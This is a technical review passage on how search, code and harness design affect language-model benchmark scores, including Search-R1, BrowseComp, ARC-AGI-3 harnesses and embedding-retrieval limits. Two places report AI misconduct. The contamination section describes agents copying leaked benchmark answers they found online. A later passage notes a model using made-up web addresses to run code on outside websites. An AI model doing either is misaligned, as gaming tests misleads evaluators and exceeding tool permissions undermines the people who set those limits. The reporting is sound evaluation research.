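Jin and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They instruct the model to reason first and, if it lacks knowledge, to write a query between two markers. The harness sends the query to a retriever and adds the three best passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to the model's input. The model reasons about them and either searches again or writes its answer between another pair of markers. It can take at most four such actions per question.

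On the perfume question, the trained model searched for the perfume, then for Spears's birthplace, and finally for McComb, Mississippi, to check what it had found. A model given the same kind of training without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, so nobody has to judge the search queries. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm raises the probability of the choices the model made in attempts that went better than expected and lowers the probability of those it made in attempts that went worse. If searching for the perfume first tends to lead to the right birthplace, the model becomes more likely to start with that search.

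The passages need special treatment because they are part of the same sequence of tokens as the model's own writing. In simplified form, training tries to increase

(1 / Σ Iₜ) × Σ Iₜ rₜ Aₜ

where both sums run over all the tokens in an attempt. Aₜ measures how much better the attempt turned out than expected, and rₜ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. (The full version also limits how much a change in rₜ can count, which prevents very large updates.) Iₜ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for tokens that the retriever supplied.

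Without Iₜ, the model would also be trained to write out Wikipedia's article on Britney Spears when its answer was correct, and not to when its answer was wrong, which would teach it nothing about searching. Excluding the retrieved tokens raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 34.3% to 43.1% and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 26.2% to 30.3%. Zhao and colleagues also excluded returned values from the loss of their large memory language model, but they did it to keep facts out of the weights.

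This training is short compared with pretraining. It takes 500 steps of 512 attempts, each at most 4,096 tokens long, so the model processes no more than about a billion tokens. Chinchilla was pretrained on over a thousand times as many. For roughly the first 100 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model mostly learned to leave out filler. After that it searched more and more often, and its reward rose quickly.

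### Larger models gained more

Jin and colleagues tested their models on seven sets of questions, four of them multi-hop. The table shows the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, for the better of two starting models at each size.

| Parameters | Reinforcement learning, no search | One fixed retrieval, no extra training | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 22.9 | 27.0 | 32.5 |
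| 7 billion | 27.6 | 30.4 | 43.1 |
| 14 billion | 35.7 | 28.1 | 47.9 |

Search-R1's lead over fixed retrieval grew from 5.5 points at 3 billion parameters to 12.7 at 7 billion and 19.8 at 14 billion. Fixed retrieval hardly improved with model size. Most of the gain came from multi-hop questions, where the 14-billion-parameter model beat fixed retrieval by about 26 points, compared with 12 on simpler questions. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 10 points on multi-hop questions and nothing on the rest. All the models used the same retriever and the same copy of Wikipedia, so the larger ones were better at using them.

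The comparison exaggerates the value of repeated searching, however, because the models with fixed retrieval had no reinforcement learning. At 14 billion parameters, a model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine did better than one with fixed retrieval. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to phrase answers in the expected way. Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 13.4% when it answered directly but 1.5% when it reasoned first, and reasoning is unlikely to have made it lose that much knowledge. A fairer baseline would be a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer from a single retrieval, which Jin and colleagues did not include.

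Reading more passages per search helped only up to a point. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.5% with one passage per search, 43.1% with three, and 40.0% with five. The average probably fell at five because the additional passages were less relevant.

### Questions that are hard to answer and easy to check

Four actions are enough for the perfume question but not for BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in 2025. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that human writers made the questions difficult to solve but gave them short answers that are easy to verify. A writer could work backwards from the answer, starting with a small museum and asking which museum opened in a disused railway station in the 1970s, had a chemist as its second director and once lost a painting in a flood. Someone who knows the name can check the clues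 in a few minutes, but finding it might mean going through hundreds of museums.

The writers confirmed that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve their questions. People find them hard too. Annotators hired for *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried using only web search. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

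OpenAI's Deep Research is one of a class of systems, now usually called deep-research agents, that repeatedly search, read pages and reason about them before writing an answer. *MiroThinker* (MiroMind Team, 2025) reports that it scored 51.5% on BrowseComp. Some general-purpose models with a search tool scored much lower, including Claude Sonnet 4 (12.2%) and a September 2025 version of Kimi K2 (7.4%). MiroThinker's smallest model, which was trained specifically for research, scored 31.1% with only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K2. These figures come from different developers and set-ups, but that can't fully explain such large differences.

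Scores have since risen above 90%. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first on Steel.dev's leaderboard with 92.2%, followed by GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement calls Astra the state of the art in browsing. The order at the top means little, because scores depend on the set-up. Another table cited on the same leaderboard puts Sol at 90.4%, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%.

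### Does a longer search help?

The MiroMind Team argue that the number of tool interactions is a third dimension of scaling, alongside model size and context length. They call this interactive scaling. Their agents can make up to 600 tool calls per question, while earlier open agents made fewer than 100.

To train the models, the researchers needed questions that reward persistence. They wrote these by following links from one web page to another, collecting facts that connect the pages, and making the details vague. A date such as 15 March 2023 became "in the spring of the 2020s", and Paris became "a European capital". The models first imitated successful searches by other models, then learned to prefer successful searches to failed ones, and finally trained with live tools using reinforcement learning.

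After reinforcement learning, the 30-billion-parameter MiroThinker made many more tool calls than the version that had only imitated examples, and scored 8 to 10 points higher on average across four benchmarks. This is the main evidence for interactive scaling, but it doesn't show that the extra calls caused the gain. Training may also have taught the model to write better queries and recognise good evidence, and the MiroMind Team report that some of the extra calls were redundant. They don't identify a number of calls at which the gains stop.

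A cleaner test would vary only the number of searches a finished model can make. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, ran BrowseComp with limits of 1, 5 and 25 turns. Its best result was 89.0% (95% confidence range 86.2% to 91.3%), from Claude Opus 5 with 25 turns. This is close to the 90.8% cited for the same model elsewhere, so much longer searches may add little for a model this strong. However, the two results come from different set-ups, and models that already score 90% on a benchmark have little room to improve.

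The evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) reports that letting web agents interact for longer significantly improved their performance, because they could explore and change their plans. But on questions where web searches return conflicting or misleading pages, GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier reasoning models often stopped improving early as they used more computation, and sometimes got worse.

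Long searches can also overflow an agent's context. MiroThinker's context holds 256,000 tokens, so it would be full after 128 calls if each returned 2,000 tokens. The harness therefore keeps all of the model's earlier reasoning and queries but only the five most recent tool results. At 600 calls, the context has room for an average of about 430 tokens per call, so the model has to rely on its earlier reasoning for information from pages that have been removed. The MiroMind Team found that discarding old results did not lower performance.

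A later version, described in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), can also restart with only the original question. This prevents a confused search from influencing the next one, but it also discards whatever that search had found.

Managing context seems to matter a lot. *LiveBrowseComp* tested 11 models in a common harness that allowed 250 steps but did not summarise or discard any of the context. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.0% on BrowseComp in this harness, while Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard lists a Google-reported score of 85.9%. The set-ups also differed in other ways, so context management may explain only part of the 19-point gap.

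### Several attempts at the same question

A system can search several times independently and choose the best answer instead of running one longer search. BrowseComp should suit this approach because its answers are easy to check.

Results in *LiveBrowseComp* give an estimate of how much this could help. MiniMax M2.5, an open model with 230 billion parameters, answered 60.4% of BrowseComp questions correctly per attempt, and at least one of four attempts was correct for 73.0% of the questions. For the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 61.4% and 69.8%. Making four attempts could therefore add at most about 13 percentage points for MiniMax and 8 for DeepSeek, and only if the system always recognised the correct answer.

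If the attempts were independent and all the questions equally hard, MiniMax would have answered 97.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts (1 − (1 − 0.604)⁴). The actual figure is much lower because the attempts tend to fail on the same questions. More attempts will therefore bring smaller and smaller gains unless the agents try different approaches.

Developers also let several agents work on one question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 88.5% in a multi-agent set-up, a reduction in errors of about a quarter. Multi-agent set-ups usually use more total computation, so the gain may not come from dividing the work.

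### Searching for what the model already knows

BrowseComp's questions are about facts that were already on the web when the questions were written, and many of those facts are also in the models' training text. To see how much this prior exposure helps, *LiveBrowseComp* tested each model without any tools, allowing four attempts per question. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once. In a similar test, five other open models answered between 20% and 26%.

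The researchers attribute these results to broad knowledge of the world. That plausibly explains most of the models' results, but MiniMax's is odd because it was the smallest open model they evaluated, and Li's work suggests that knowledge of obscure facts depends mainly on a model's total parameter count. MiniMax may have been trained on BrowseComp questions or very similar ones.

Knowledge also influenced how the models searched. More than half of their queries contained key information that had first appeared in the models' own reasoning, not in anything they had retrieved. An agent looking for the museum might think of a likely candidate, search for its name and check it against the clues. This is a sensible method that people also use, but it works only if the searcher can think of the right candidate.

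The models were worse at following leads. After a search returned evidence for the correct answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. In another experiment, the researchers removed all the supporting documents from a fixed collection and let the models search what was left. On average, the models answered 6.2% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without search. The test was harsh because some of the remaining documents looked relevant but were misleading. Still, when searching, the models often missed questions they could have answered correctly from memory.

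To reduce the influence of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days, such as a newly disclosed software vulnerability. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% correctly. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop ranged from 14 to 36 points and averaged 29. (The abstract gives a range of 25 to 40 points, which doesn't match the published scores.) People solved 31% of the new questions, almost the same as for BrowseComp, so the new questions don't seem harder to research.

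These results suggest that a good part of a high BrowseComp score comes from parametric knowledge, even when the agent runs many searches. But they also show that agents can answer many questions without that knowledge, since nearly all of the 43.2% that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored on the new questions must have come from searching. The old benchmark's rankings are still informative, although the researchers say they no longer reliably predict performance. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order.

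### Finding the answers to the test

An agent with access to the web can also find the benchmark itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for cases in which a search returns a page with the test question and its answer, so the agent can copy the answer instead of working it out. These pages were usually on Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets.

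*Search-Time Data Contamination* reports that, for about 3% of questions on three widely used benchmarks, agents found the dataset containing the correct answers. Accuracy on those questions fell when the researchers blocked access to Hugging Face. Such a leak can raise a benchmark score by at most about 3 percentage points, and by less if the agent would have answered some of the questions correctly anyway.

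Old exam questions leak much more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested the open agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks. They distinguished between pages that only mention a benchmark, pages that contain a question's text, and pages that also give its answer. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answer online for 24% of the questions. Exam-preparation sites and forums have copied such questions many times.

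The agent usually answered correctly once it found a leaked answer. On MedQA, another exam benchmark, its provisional answer was correct 8% of the time just before it found one and 90% of the time on the next turn.

Even so, leaks explain only a small part of the benefit of search. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 72.5% without search and 87.3% with it. Excluding the questions with leaked answers lowers the score with search only to about 84.7%. On MedXpertQA, a harder benchmark, search raised the score from 28.5% to 40.6%, although the agent found leaked answers for fewer than 1% of the questions.

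Wang and colleagues' estimate that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4% may be too high. It appears to come from 149 medical questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those for which no benchmark-related web addresses turned up. But it found explicit answers to only three questions, and without those three it would have scored 23.3%. The questions for which no such addresses turned up may simply have been harder.

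How often an agent sees leaked answers doesn't reliably show how much they raise its score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have helped much.

The measured effect on BrowseComp scores is tiny. Anthropic rechecked Claude Opus 4.6's results with a better method for detecting what it calls unintended solutions. It found three more in the single-agent results and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent results it found 11, blocked the pages responsible and ran those questions again. Eight of the answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. These corrections cover only the cases Anthropic's method detected.

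Blocking known sources is the most common countermeasure. The MiroMind Team, for example, prevented their agents from opening Hugging Face. But a blocklist can't cover every forum and exam site, and restricting an agent to reputable sources may not solve the problem. Valyu, a commercial research agent that seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers for the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

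Wang and colleagues recommend giving all agents the same isolated collection of documents, publishing the record of each search, and restricting access to test questions. An isolated collection makes comparisons fairer but doesn't test how well an agent handles the live web. New questions, such as those in *LiveBrowseComp*, test this at least until their answers spread online or enter the training text of later models.

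## How much of a current system's score comes from its tools?

Tools account for anywhere from almost none to almost all of a system's score, depending on the test. Anthropic's newest models gain less than three points from tools on research-level mathematics, but tools at least double their scores on a test of reading unusual charts. Most of the usable comparisons come from Anthropic, which often tests the same model with and without tools under otherwise similar conditions.

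### The same model with and without tools

In September 2026, Anthropic published scores with and without tools for Claude Fable 5.1 and two slightly older models. Each cell in the table gives the score without tools first.

| Test | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXivMath (research mathematics) | 90.8 → 91.3 | not given | 91.3 → 93.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 56.6 → 63.6 | 57.8 → 63.8 | 60.9 → 65.0 |
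| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 83.4 → 85.5 | 82.7 → 87.1 | 85.4 → 85.1 |
| BenchCAD (modelling machine parts) | 36.6 → 82.1 | 37.6 → 67.5 | 43.7 → 84.3 |
| Chartography (specialised charts) | 29.6 → 83.0 | 36.6 → 84.2 | 42.6 → 86.2 |

The Opus 5 figures for ArXivMath come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published in July. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran this test on Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards.

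ArXivMath has 49 problems, drawn from the abstracts of papers posted in June 2026. Anthropic ran each problem four times, for a total of 196 attempts. Opus 5's gain from tools therefore amounts to one extra correct attempt, and the newer model's to five. Anthropic warns that the newer model may have seen some of the abstracts in training. Opus 5 also got full marks on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools, so an interpreter could not have raised its score.

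Small models in 2025 gained much more from tools. In Lin and Xu's experiments, an interpreter raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 by almost 17 points. The newest models can evidently do in text much of what an 8-billion-parameter model needed code for. But these tests use problems with solutions short enough to write out, so they don't show how a model would handle a calculation with millions of steps.

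On Humanity's Last Exam, the tools include web search and code execution, so the gain of four to seven points combines the effects of lookup and computation. The gain is probably small because the question writers tried to exclude anything a quick search could answer.

The largest gains in the table are on Chartography, which has little to do with looking up facts. It asks for readings from charts such as wind roses and contour maps. With tools, the model can crop the image and run code on it, for example to enlarge a crowded corner. Anthropic reports that using tools this way can be much more cost-effective than letting the model think for longer.

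In BenchCAD, the model sees drawings of an industrial part and writes a program that builds the part in three dimensions. The score measures how closely the shape it builds overlaps with the original part. The model writes a program with or without tools, but with tools it can also run it, look at the resulting shape and correct its mistakes.

Tools can supply nearly the whole score on questions about recent or obscure facts. They did so for GPT-5.4 on the new questions in *LiveBrowseComp* and for Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where retrieval raised the score from 1.5% to 74.0%. How much tools matter on a test therefore depends largely on which questions its designers choose.

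### Scores from different set-ups

Even a single developer's estimate of the gain from tools can change between reports. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 scored 56.3% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.7% with them, a gain of 8.4 points. In September, it reported a gain of 7.0 points. The September tests used a more restricted tool for opening web pages, which accepted only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. Anthropic added this restriction after finding that a model could use addresses it made up to run code on outside websites. Anthropic also used a newer model to check for leaked answers. Either change, or chance, could have lowered the score with tools.

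The token budget varies too. The web page *Humanity's Last Exam* summarises Anthropic's results for the earlier Mythos Preview, which scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. With tools, that model could use up to 3 million tokens per question, whereas Anthropic's later tests set the limit at 1 million.

Comparisons between developers are even less reliable. In September, OpenAI published a table listing GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% and Fable 5.1 at 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The table has no scores without tools, and its figures for Anthropic's models match Anthropic's published figures. The 7.8-point difference may reflect the models, the tools, the token budgets or the grading.

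Another model's score without tools can't substitute for Astra's missing one. Buntz (2026), in *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos*, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 41.4% without tools. Subtracting this from Astra's 57.2% would attribute every improvement OpenAI made between the two models to the tools.

Comparing scores with and without tools can mislead even for the same model if different organizations measured them. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests, measured Opus 5 at 53% on this exam, about three points below Anthropic's score without tools. Subtracting that 53% from Anthropic's July score with tools would inflate the gain from 8.4 points to almost 12.

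The one complete pair of scores from another developer is for an updated version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, an index of published scores, lists DeepSeek's figures as 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them. This gain of 17.3 points is about four times Fable 5.1's. It suggests that tools can make up for a good deal of missing knowledge or skill, but DeepSeek doesn't describe the tools in detail.

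### A better memory for the same model

The most widely discussed gain of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, and it came from a change to the harness that gave the model no new information. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results in two harnesses and the cost of each run.

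| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |

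Suppose a model works out that pushing a yellow block opens a door. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down, so if the model didn't write down this rule, it has to work it out again. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary (compaction).

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost track of its early moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many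 tokens. OpenAI has an interest in making its software look good, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra are consistent with this result.

Neither harness lets the model search the web or run code, and both supply the information needed to solve the games. The improvement therefore comes from better working memory. The model offloads its working notes to the harness, and those notes contain reasoning that its weights have already produced.

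The result with reasoning effort set to none doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Astra should have little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, yet the Provider Adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. Compaction may have produced much of that gain by keeping a record of early moves. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI gives separate scores for the two features.

The better memory also saved money and time, because the model didn't have to rediscover rules it remembered. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

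OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had repeated the comparison without saying so. When Astra also uses the Standard harness, its lead over Sol falls from 92 percentage points to 55.

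But TNW's headline overstates the case, because a lead of 55 points in the same harness has to come from the model. Even with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3%, though on a different set of games. Astra's result needed both a stronger model and a harness that preserved its work.

Strands Agents has since claimed a larger effect from its own open-source harness, reporting that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. If other groups can reproduce this, switching harnesses would raise Opus 5's score by more than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra in the Standard harness. Until then, the result deserves less weight than ARC Prize's tests because it comes from a vendor testing its own product.

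ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, and there the model did build tools. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict where patrols would move. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare them directly with those of people, who had no code interpreter.

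### Do tools help small models more?

If tools can replace parameters, the scores of a small model and a large one should be closer when both have the same tools. In most of the available comparisons, they are. The table includes experiments from earlier sections and results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview from *Claude Opus 4.6*, another summary of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so the rows for its models compare a weaker model with a stronger one.

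| Test and tool | Smaller or weaker model | Larger or stronger model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with a datastore (Fang and colleagues) | 6.4B: 48.7 → 60.6 | 77.8B: 76.3 → 81.9 | 27.6 → 21.3 |
| Mathematics with an interpreter (Li and colleagues) | 1.5B: 48.1 → 56.4 | 32B: 77.5 → 81.3 | 29.4 → 24.9 |
| FigQA, scientific figures | Opus 4.6: 58.5 → 75.1 | Mythos Preview: 79.7 → 89.0 | 21.2 → 13.9 |
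| ScreenSpot-Pro, finding items on a screen | Opus 4.6: 57.7 → 83.1 | Mythos Preview: 79.5 → 92.8 | 21.8 → 9.7 |
| Chartography | Opus 5: 29.6 → 83.0 | Fable 5.1: 42.6 → 86.2 | 13.0 → 3.2 |
| Repeated search (Jin and colleagues) | 3B: 22.9 → 32.5 | 14B: 35.7 → 47.9 | 12.8 → 15.4 |

In the first five rows, the gap shrinks mainly because the weaker model has more mistakes to correct. The datastore removed 23% of each model's errors on MMLU, and tools removed 76% of each model's errors on Chartography. In the other three rows, the stronger model lost a slightly larger share of its errors than the weaker one.

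If a tool removes the same share s of the errors of two models with error rates e₁ and e₂, the gap between them falls from e₁ − e₂ to (1 − s)(e₁ − e₂). The weaker model catches up in percentage points, but the ratio of their error rates stays the same. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the larger model made a little under half as many mistakes as the smaller one, both with and without the datastore. Whether tools narrowed the gap therefore depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio of errors, much as Singh and colleagues' answer depended on whether they measured probability or accuracy.

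Jin and colleagues' search experiment is the exception in the table and the only one in which the model has to plan a series of lookups. Model size made almost no difference when the system retrieved passages only once per question, but the largest model led the smallest by 15 points when the models controlled the search. A small model can copy a date from a passage about as well as a large one, but it is worse at working out what to search for next.

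The gain from search doesn't grow steadily with model size. Search-R1 outscored models trained with reinforcement learning but no search engine by 9.6 points at 3 billion parameters, 15.5 at 7 billion and 12.2 at 14 billion. These results suggest that a model needs a certain amount of skill before it can search well, though three sizes are too few to show where the gain peaks. Toolformer showed a similar threshold for simpler tools.

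Size still matters among models trained for long research tasks. Wizwand's *Autonomous Agent Problem Solving on Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of published results, lists the 30-billion-parameter MiroThinker at 33.4% and the 72-billion-parameter version at 37.7%. Without tool-free scores for the same models, we can't tell whether tools widened or narrowed that gap. The smaller MiroThinker also beat DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger general-purpose model that scored 29.8%, so training with tools can evidently outweigh a large difference in size.

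Models that score almost the same without tools can also differ in how well they use them. On BenchCAD, Opus 5 and Fable 5 were one point apart without tools, but Opus 5 led by almost 15 points with them. Running its program and seeing a misshapen part helps a model only if it can work out what went wrong and fix it. That ability has to come from the weights, so a test without tools can miss an important difference between two models.

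Later models may need a particular tool less. With tools, Mythos Preview scored 92.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find a given button or menu in a screenshot. Less than five months after Buntz compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 92.7% for Astra without tools. The set-ups may differ, but training seems able to eventually provide some of what a tool once added, at least when the tool helps a model see or calculate. Training can't provide facts that appeared after it ended.

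## What cannot be moved out of the weights?

A tool helps only if the model calls it and uses the result, so the model must still detect that it needs help, write a query that will find the right material, judge what comes back, and combine it with the rest of the problem.

Each job can fail on its own. A model asked for the colour of something obscure may answer "red" without searching, because red is a common answer. A search based on one programming problem may miss another that is solved the same way, because the two share few words. A passage about a "supermarket giant" can lead a system to name Asda as Britain's largest supermarket, when the right answer is Tesco. A system asked for an actor who appeared in two television series may find the cast of one and name the wrong person from it.

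### Knowing when to search

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts such as a person's birthplace or a film's director. The paper measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, larger models did only slightly better from memory. A model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly, one with 20 billion answered 16%, and GPT-3 answered 19%.

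The researchers then put the best-matching Wikipedia paragraph in front of each question. This raised GPT-3's overall score by about 7 points, but the model also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the paragraph.

| GPT-3's answer | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the paragraph | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with the paragraph | 17% | 88% |
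| Right only without the paragraph | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval helped most with questions about obscure subjects. GPT-3 could often answer questions about popular subjects without it, and a poor retrieved paragraph could lead the model to a wrong answer. Using retrieved paragraphs only when they helped would have raised GPT-3's score from 41% to 51%.

The researchers captured part of this gain with a method they call adaptive retrieval. The system searches only when the subject's page views fall below a threshold, set separately for each type of fact. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than any system that treated all questions alike. With a retriever that matches words, GPT-3 needed to search on only 40% of the questions. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little, because they had to search on almost all of them.

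Adaptive retrieval uses a table of page views, rather than the model's weights, to decide when to search. This works only because every PopQA question names its subject. If a question describes a museum in a disused railway station without naming it, the system has no page to look up. Search-R1 handles such questions by training the model itself to decide when to search.

### Asking for the right documents

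Most retrievers turn a query into a single vector, which limits which sets of documents they can return. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and four documents lie at the corners of a square. The retriever ranks documents by how far they lie in the query's direction, so a straight line always separates its top two from the others. It can return documents at two neighbouring corners, but never at two opposite ones. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) cites the general result that vectors of d numbers cannot separate every possible set of documents from the rest once a collection has more than d + 1 documents.

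Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated how many numbers, or dimensions, a vector needs. They assume that for every set of k documents out of n, some query must rank that set first, and that each document in the set must outscore every other document by at least 2γ. The query vectors for two different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of such vectors fit into d dimensions. This gives

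d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, retrieving every pair takes at least 12 dimensions, every set of 100 takes 425, and every set of 1,000 takes 3,296. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000.

When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test, they needed more than 18 dimensions to retrieve every pair from 100 documents, while the formula gives a minimum of 4. However, nobody will ever ask for most of the possible sets of documents. Weller and colleagues reply that queries increasingly combine conditions, as in "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", which can bring together documents that have little else in common.

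Their test set, LIMIT, contains 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like. Its 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes X?", and each has exactly two correct profiles. All the correct profiles come from a group of 46, and the queries cover almost every possible pair in that group. The single-vector models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100. When the search was limited to those 46 profiles, the best model still put fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two.

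BM25, which matches words, had a near-perfect score on the full set. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score on that smaller set fell by almost 90%.

The dimension limit doesn't explain why the embedding models failed. Weller and colleagues could fit the 46-profile version into 12 dimensions, and the models they tested have at least 1,024. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found that the main difficulty is producing the query vector. They kept the document vectors fixed for 20 datasets and used the known correct documents to calculate a good query vector for each question. On nearly every dataset, these vectors found at least 95% of the relevant documents, whereas the embedding models' own query vectors mostly found less than half.

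The gap was large on BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions often share few words with the documents that help answer them. After fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter embedder found 98% of the relevant documents for its training questions but only 25% for new ones. On new LIMIT queries, it found 7%. A suitable query vector almost always existed, but the embedder had not learned to produce it.

Wikum and colleagues calculated their vectors from the answers, so their result doesn't show that a network could learn to produce them. They also prove that, for an artificial task they constructed, a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance, even though a small network could produce perfect queries.

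### Ways around a single vector

One remedy is a reranker, which reads the question and the documents together. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, it answered every query correctly. But reading a whole collection for each question takes too much computation, so a reranker normally receives only the documents found by a first search and can't recover any that the search missed.

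Multi-vector retrievers keep a separate vector for each token. For each query token, they find the closest document token, then sum or average the scores. The words "Hawaiian pizza" can therefore match the same words in a long profile, even if the rest of the profile is about other things. In Wikum and colleagues' experiments, a fine-tuned multi-vector model found 99.8% of the correct profiles for new LIMIT queries.

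Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, study queries made up of several conditions, each with alternatives, such as "red or blue, and cotton or linen". They prove that as the number of conditions and alternatives increases, the dimension that single vectors need can grow exponentially, while the size of a multi-vector representation grows only polynomially. On ANDOR, a shopping benchmark based on such queries, multi-vector models did about twice as well as single-vector ones after fine-tuning. *NeoMME* (2026) cautions that proofs and artificial tests like these don't establish an advantage on every task. Multi-vector retrieval also needs more storage, because the number of vectors grows with the length of the text.

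An agent can instead split a hard query into several easy ones. It can search for novels from 1849, search again for novels by George Sand, and merge the lists. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports that an agent making repeated searches with standard retrievers did significantly better than a single vector search on BRIGHT and another benchmark of complex searches, though it used more computation. The agent's language model can, for example, recognise that a programming problem needs dynamic programming and search for that term. The language model now forms the query instead of the embedder, so query formation still depends on trained parameters.

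### When a tool and the model disagree

In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) studied how often a model's answer from memory differs from its answer with a tool. They asked seven models questions in mathematics, science and other subjects, telling them to use only memory first, then only tools. The table shows the results as percentages of all questions.

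| Model | Answers differed | Only the tool answer was right | Only the memory answer was right | Both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
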